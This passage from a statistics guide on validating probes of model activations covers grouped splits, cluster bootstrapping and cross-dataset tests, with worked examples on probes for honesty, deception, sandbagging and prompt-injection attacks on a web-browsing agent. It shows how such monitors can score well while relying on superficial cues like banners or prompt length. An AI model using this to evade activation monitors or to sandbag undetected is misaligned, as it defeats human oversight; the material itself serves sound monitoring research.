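Suppose the 40 answers in the pool come from 10 prompt templates, each with four paraphrases. The model answered every paraphrase of five templates honestly and every paraphrase of the other five dishonestly. The researcher holds out 5 honest and 5 dishonest answers at random. For any held-out answer, the chance that the other three answers from its template are also held out is 4/19 × 3/18 × 2/17, or 0.4%.

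A probe that has learned nothing about honesty could give each held-out answer the label of the training answers from the same template. It would classify all ten held-out answers correctly on about 99% of resplits, but it would do no better than chance on new templates. A real linear probe can do nearly the same thing, because it has enough dimensions to separate ten clusters of similar activations whatever their labels are.

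Shuffling the 40 labels individually makes the result look even better. Answers from the same template then get different labels, which removes the probe's advantage, so the shuffled scores fall to around 0.5 and the true score is higher than all of them. The researcher should instead shuffle whole templates, giving all four answers the same new label. The probe then does as well on shuffled labels as on the true ones. There are only 252 ways to label five of the ten templates honest, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

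When linked examples have opposite labels, splitting them up can push scores below chance instead, as happened with Marks's truth probes.

### How much evidence linked examples contain

Linked examples are worth fewer independent ones, for the same reason that overlapping splits are. For N rows in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same group, *Model validation in machine learning* gives the effective sample size as

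N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For the 40 answers from 10 templates, m is 4, and ρ measures how strongly the direction's successes and failures cluster within templates.

| Correlation within a template | Effective number of examples | Standard deviation of accuracy on all 40 if the true value is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 0.115 |
| 0.8 | 11.8 | 0.134 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.145 |

Paraphrases are usually very similar, so the effective number is probably closer to 10 than 40. Researchers rarely know ρ with any precision, and the guide recommends treating the number of groups as the main sample size.

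### Splitting by group

To keep linked examples together, the researcher draws groups instead of rows:

1. Record where each row came from, such as its template, contrast pair or conversation. Paraphrases and edited copies keep the identity of the original.
2. Draw whole groups at random, from each class separately if every group has a single label.
3. Put every row of those groups in the holdout set and fit the direction on the rest.
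4. Score the direction, averaging within each group first if large groups should not count for more than small ones.

Holding out one honest and one dishonest template leaves 32 answers from eight templates for training. There are only 25 such splits, compared with 240 million when the researcher draws individual answers, so it is easy to run them all. The scores will vary a lot, because each holdout set contains only two templates.

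Splitting by the wrong group can make results look precise as well as good. For the earlier example of 600 brain-recording segments from 30 people, *Model validation in machine learning* gives a constructed accuracy of 97.0% under ten-fold cross-validation on individual segments, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 percentage points between folds. Holding out one whole person at a time lowers the accuracy to 71.0%.

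The right group to split by depends on how the researcher will use the direction. If a monitor will be used only on new wordings of the same ten templates, a split by rows is a suitable test. Most claims about a direction for honesty extend beyond the templates in the dataset, so a split by rows is not enough to test them.

### Bootstrapping groups

Computing a confidence interval for linked examples also requires resampling whole groups. Suppose a fixed direction, fitted to other data, classifies all four answers correctly for each of seven templates and all four incorrectly for each of three others. Resampling individual answers gives a standard error of 0.072 for its accuracy, but resampling whole templates gives 0.145.

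*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) used this method, known as the cluster bootstrap, to evaluate probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI agent reads. Li and colleagues ran the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B through 80 recorded web-browsing tasks and inserted an attack at one step of each. They placed the attack in a banner on the screenshot, in the page's underlying text, or in the output of a tool. For each placement, they trained a linear probe to distinguish attacked steps from clean ones.

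They kept all steps of a task on the same side of the split, with 48 tasks for training, 12 for validation and 20 for testing. For each placement, the test set had 20 attacked steps and about 200 clean ones. They computed the intervals as follows:

1. Keep the trained probe and the split fixed.
2. Draw 20 tasks with replacement from the 20 test tasks.
3. Collect all the steps of each drawn task and compute the AUROC.
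4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report the middle 95% of the values.

The probe for banners had an AUROC of 0.998, with an interval from 0.991 to 1.000. The probe for page text scored 0.705 (0.600 to 0.818), and the one for tool output scored 0.771 (0.630 to 0.902).

As Li and colleagues point out, these intervals cover only the variation from the choice of test tasks. They don't cover how the probe would change with different training tasks, or how the result would change with different attack texts. They also don't account for the researchers choosing some of their follow-up analyses after seeing the first results. Resplitting the 80 tasks and refitting the probe would capture some of the variation from the training tasks, but not the variation from the attack texts.

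Each placement had only five attack texts, each used at three positions, and a split by task lets the same texts appear in both training and testing. When Li and colleagues held out each of the 15 combinations of text and position in turn, the AUROC for banners still averaged 0.992, but it ranged from 0.446 to 1.000 for page text and from 0.233 to 1.000 for tool output. Part of that range is noise, since 80 attacks over 15 combinations is only about five each. The test was also lenient, because the held-out text stayed in the training data at its other two positions. A stricter split would hold out a text and a set of tasks together and drop every training step that shares either, which would leave less data for fitting.

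### Cues that run through the whole pool

Grouped splits can expose a probe that recognises particular templates or tasks, but not one that relies on a cue that separates the classes throughout the pool, because every training and holdout set contains that cue.

In the banner experiment, every attacked screenshot had a banner and no clean one did. To find out what the probe had learned, Li and colleagues changed the banner's content, kept its step, position, font and colour the same, and scored the result with the same probe.

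| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean steps | AUROC of real attacks against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack text | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instructions | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe separated meaningless characters from clean screenshots as well as it separated real attacks, so its 0.998 isn't evidence that it detects malicious instructions. It may still respond partly to meaning. The interval for the 0.489 runs from 0.327 to 0.647, which is consistent with a moderate difference between attacks and scrambled text. Real attacks also tended to score above harmless instructions, although there were only five of those.

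An earlier control had instead made the probe look specific to attacks, because its AUROC for harmless banners against clean steps was only 0.537. But those banners differed from the attacks in colour and length, and a control is informative only if it matches the attack in everything except the property of interest.

Resplitting would very probably have produced AUROCs in a narrow range close to 0.998. The AUROC stayed between 0.994 and 0.998 when the penalty on large weights varied over five orders of magnitude, and a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 0.492. A permutation test would therefore have found a relationship between activations and labels, and that relationship was real because the banner itself was related to the labels.

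For the two text placements, Li and colleagues trained a classifier on four numbers: the step's position in the task, the length of the task, the length of the prompt, and how much longer the prompt was than its clean version. Its AUROC was 1.000 on both, compared with 0.705 and 0.771 for the probes. The last number is enough to identify the attacked prompts, because inserting an attack always lengthens the prompt. A monitor in real use wouldn't have the clean version for comparison, and the probes' lower scores show that they did not fully exploit this cue. But the baseline shows that a classifier can score perfectly on this test without using the content of the attacks.

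A more direct check compared attacks with harmless insertions of roughly the same length. On this check, the probes had AUROCs of 0.355 and 0.362, so they tended to rank the harmless text above the attack.

A word-count baseline is an even simpler check for directions fitted to text. In a forum post, one researcher described such a check on a probe for models that use a randomising procedure to misbehave so rarely that ordinary testing would probably miss it. The probe, a difference of means, had a held-out AUROC of 0.94. A classifier that only counted the words in the prompts, without using activations or answers, reached 0.90. Words such as "hex", "ascii" and "divide", which the researcher had added to keep the model on task, predicted many of the labels.

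The researcher had decided in advance that a baseline score above 0.75 would count against the dataset. If the baseline's score comes from all 50 prompts in the study's 25 pairs, its standard error is about 0.05. The probe's lead of 0.04 over the baseline is therefore weak evidence that the activations add anything. In one pair, the negative prompt spelled out a calculation and the positive prompt only hinted at one, and the probe ranked the negative prompt above the positive one. This is what would happen if the probe were following the wording of the instructions, though a single pair proves little.

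### Testing on another dataset

A direction that relies on a cue found in only one pool should fail on data without that cue. Another researcher, also in a forum post, tested this for deception, using three datasets that the AI safety organisation Apollo Research released. The datasets cover roleplaying, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). The researcher trained logistic-regression probes on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, then tested each probe on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on and on the other two datasets.

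The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 tests on a different dataset. In 25 of those tests, the average was 0.52, about what random guessing would give. In the other five, probes trained on roleplaying scored only 0.157 to 0.273 on sandbagging, so they consistently ranked deceptive answers below honest ones. Bootstrap standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance can't explain the reversed rankings. Flipping the probe's sign would fix them, but nobody could know to do so without labelled examples from the new dataset.

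Before switching to cross-validation, the researcher also tried single splits with different seeds, with only about 17 honest dialogues in each holdout set. AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97. Resplitting addresses this spread of 0.09, but changing the dataset lowered the average AUROC by more than 0.4.

The drop could have causes other than the probes learning superficial cues. The datasets may involve different kinds of deception, with no single direction for all of them. The sandbagging answers were also multiple-choice, while the roleplaying ones were free text. A 70-billion-parameter model had written all the answers, so the smaller models were only reading another model's deceptive answers. Even so, the probes scored 0.99 to 1.00 within the sandbagging dataset on every model, including the smallest, which suggests an easy cue such as formatting.

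These results deserve less weight because they come from a forum post, which isn't peer reviewed. The post cites two papers with similar findings. By its account, Kirch and colleagues tested probes for eight behaviours, and AUROC fell most for deception when the subject matter changed. Kumar found cross-dataset AUROCs for deception as low as 0.147.

If a pool combines several sources, a researcher can hold out each source in turn. *Model validation in machine learning* illustrates this with invented figures for 600 scans from three hospitals. Mixing the hospitals in every fold gives 93.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between folds. Holding out one hospital at a time gives 89%, 80% and 61%. For a learned direction, the sources might be different writers, topics or models that generated the text. Three sources allow only three such tests, however many examples each contains.

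### The case for one untouched holdout set

A researcher who resplits a pool, changes the method and resplits again has tuned the method on every example. Setting aside one holdout set until the end avoids this. It also tests the exact vector that a team will use, whereas resplitting tests many vectors, each fitted to part of the pool. If the held-out examples come from separate groups, their results are independent, so a Wilson interval works without correction for overlap. A single holdout set also requires only one fit, which matters when fitting takes a lot of compute.

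A separate holdout set protects against tuning only until one of its results changes a decision. After that, its score can be inflated in the same way as the best score chosen from many layers, and the researcher needs a fresh test set.

The holdout set also has to be large enough. If a fixed direction has a true accuracy of 0.7 and a quarter of the pool is held out, resplitting can halve the standard error for a pool of any size, but this makes little practical difference when the pool is large.

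| Pool | Held out | Standard error from one split | Lowest standard error from resplitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.145 | 0.072 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.046 | 0.023 |
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 40,000 | 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

Nwadike and colleagues had little to gain from resplitting. They chose their probes' settings on validation data and reported results only on the 16,114 test traces. The probes' AUROC for predicting a correct final answer reached about 0.94 by the end of a trace. Assuming classes of similar size and independent traces, the standard error is about 0.002. They trained probes at many positions and in many parts of the model, so 100 resplits would have added a lot of computation for almost no gain in precision. A precise score doesn't show that a direction is useful for steering, and none of their directions consistently improved the model's reasoning.

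*Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (Mutlu, 2026) reports both kinds of test. The classifier predicts whether an integer is odd or even from its binary digits, after a signal-processing filter has mixed neighbouring digits. The last digit gives the right answer, so no labels are in doubt. Mutlu chose the settings using some of the integers from 0 to 10,000, fixed them, and then scored the classifier once on 2,001 held-out integers. Its accuracy was 84.26%, with a Wilson interval from 82.60% to 85.79%.

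Twenty resplits then averaged 84.20%, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. They confirmed that the first split was typical, but changed the estimate by only 0.06 points. Mutlu treats the standard deviation as descriptive because the test sets overlap.

The single score and the resplits did not show that accuracy would drop on larger numbers. It fell to 79.98% for integers from 10,001 to 20,000 and to 59.69% for those from 100,001 to 1,000,000, where the classifier labeled about 90% of the numbers odd. Classifiers that Mutlu retrained on numbers of similar length scored between 78% and 88%, so the method still worked on larger numbers, but the classifier fitted to small ones didn't carry over to them.

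A holdout set from the same pool as the training data shares that pool's cues and limits, no matter how large or carefully protected it is. Detecting those cues and limits requires examples from a different source.

### Thirty new examples or 1,000 more resplits

Suppose a researcher has already resplit the pool of 40 unrelated answers 100 times and has time either to run 1,000 more resplits or to collect 30 new answers. For a fixed direction with a true accuracy of 0.7, the extra resplits lower the standard error from 0.074 to 0.073. Scoring the direction on all 70 answers lowers it to 0.055, which is lower than any number of resplits of the original 40 could reach.

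If the direction comes from the pool, the researcher can fit it to all 40 answers and test it on the 30 new ones. The standard error is then 0.084, slightly more than the 0.074 from resplitting. But the 0.074 leaves out most of the effect of refitting and describes directions fitted to only 30 answers. The new score applies to the exact vector the researcher will use. If that vector gets 21 of the 30 new answers right, the Wilson interval is 0.52 to 0.83, and the coin-toss p-value is 0.02, which requires no shuffling to compute.

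The new answers have to come from prompts unrelated to the original ones. If the original 40 answers came from 10 templates, with a correlation of 0.8 between answers from the same template, 30 more paraphrases of those templates would raise the effective number of examples only from 11.8 to 12.1. Answers to 30 unrelated prompts would raise it by 30.

New answers from a different source can also expose a shared cue. If the direction depends entirely on a cue that the new answers lack, it will perform at chance and get 21 or more of the 30 right only 2% of the time.
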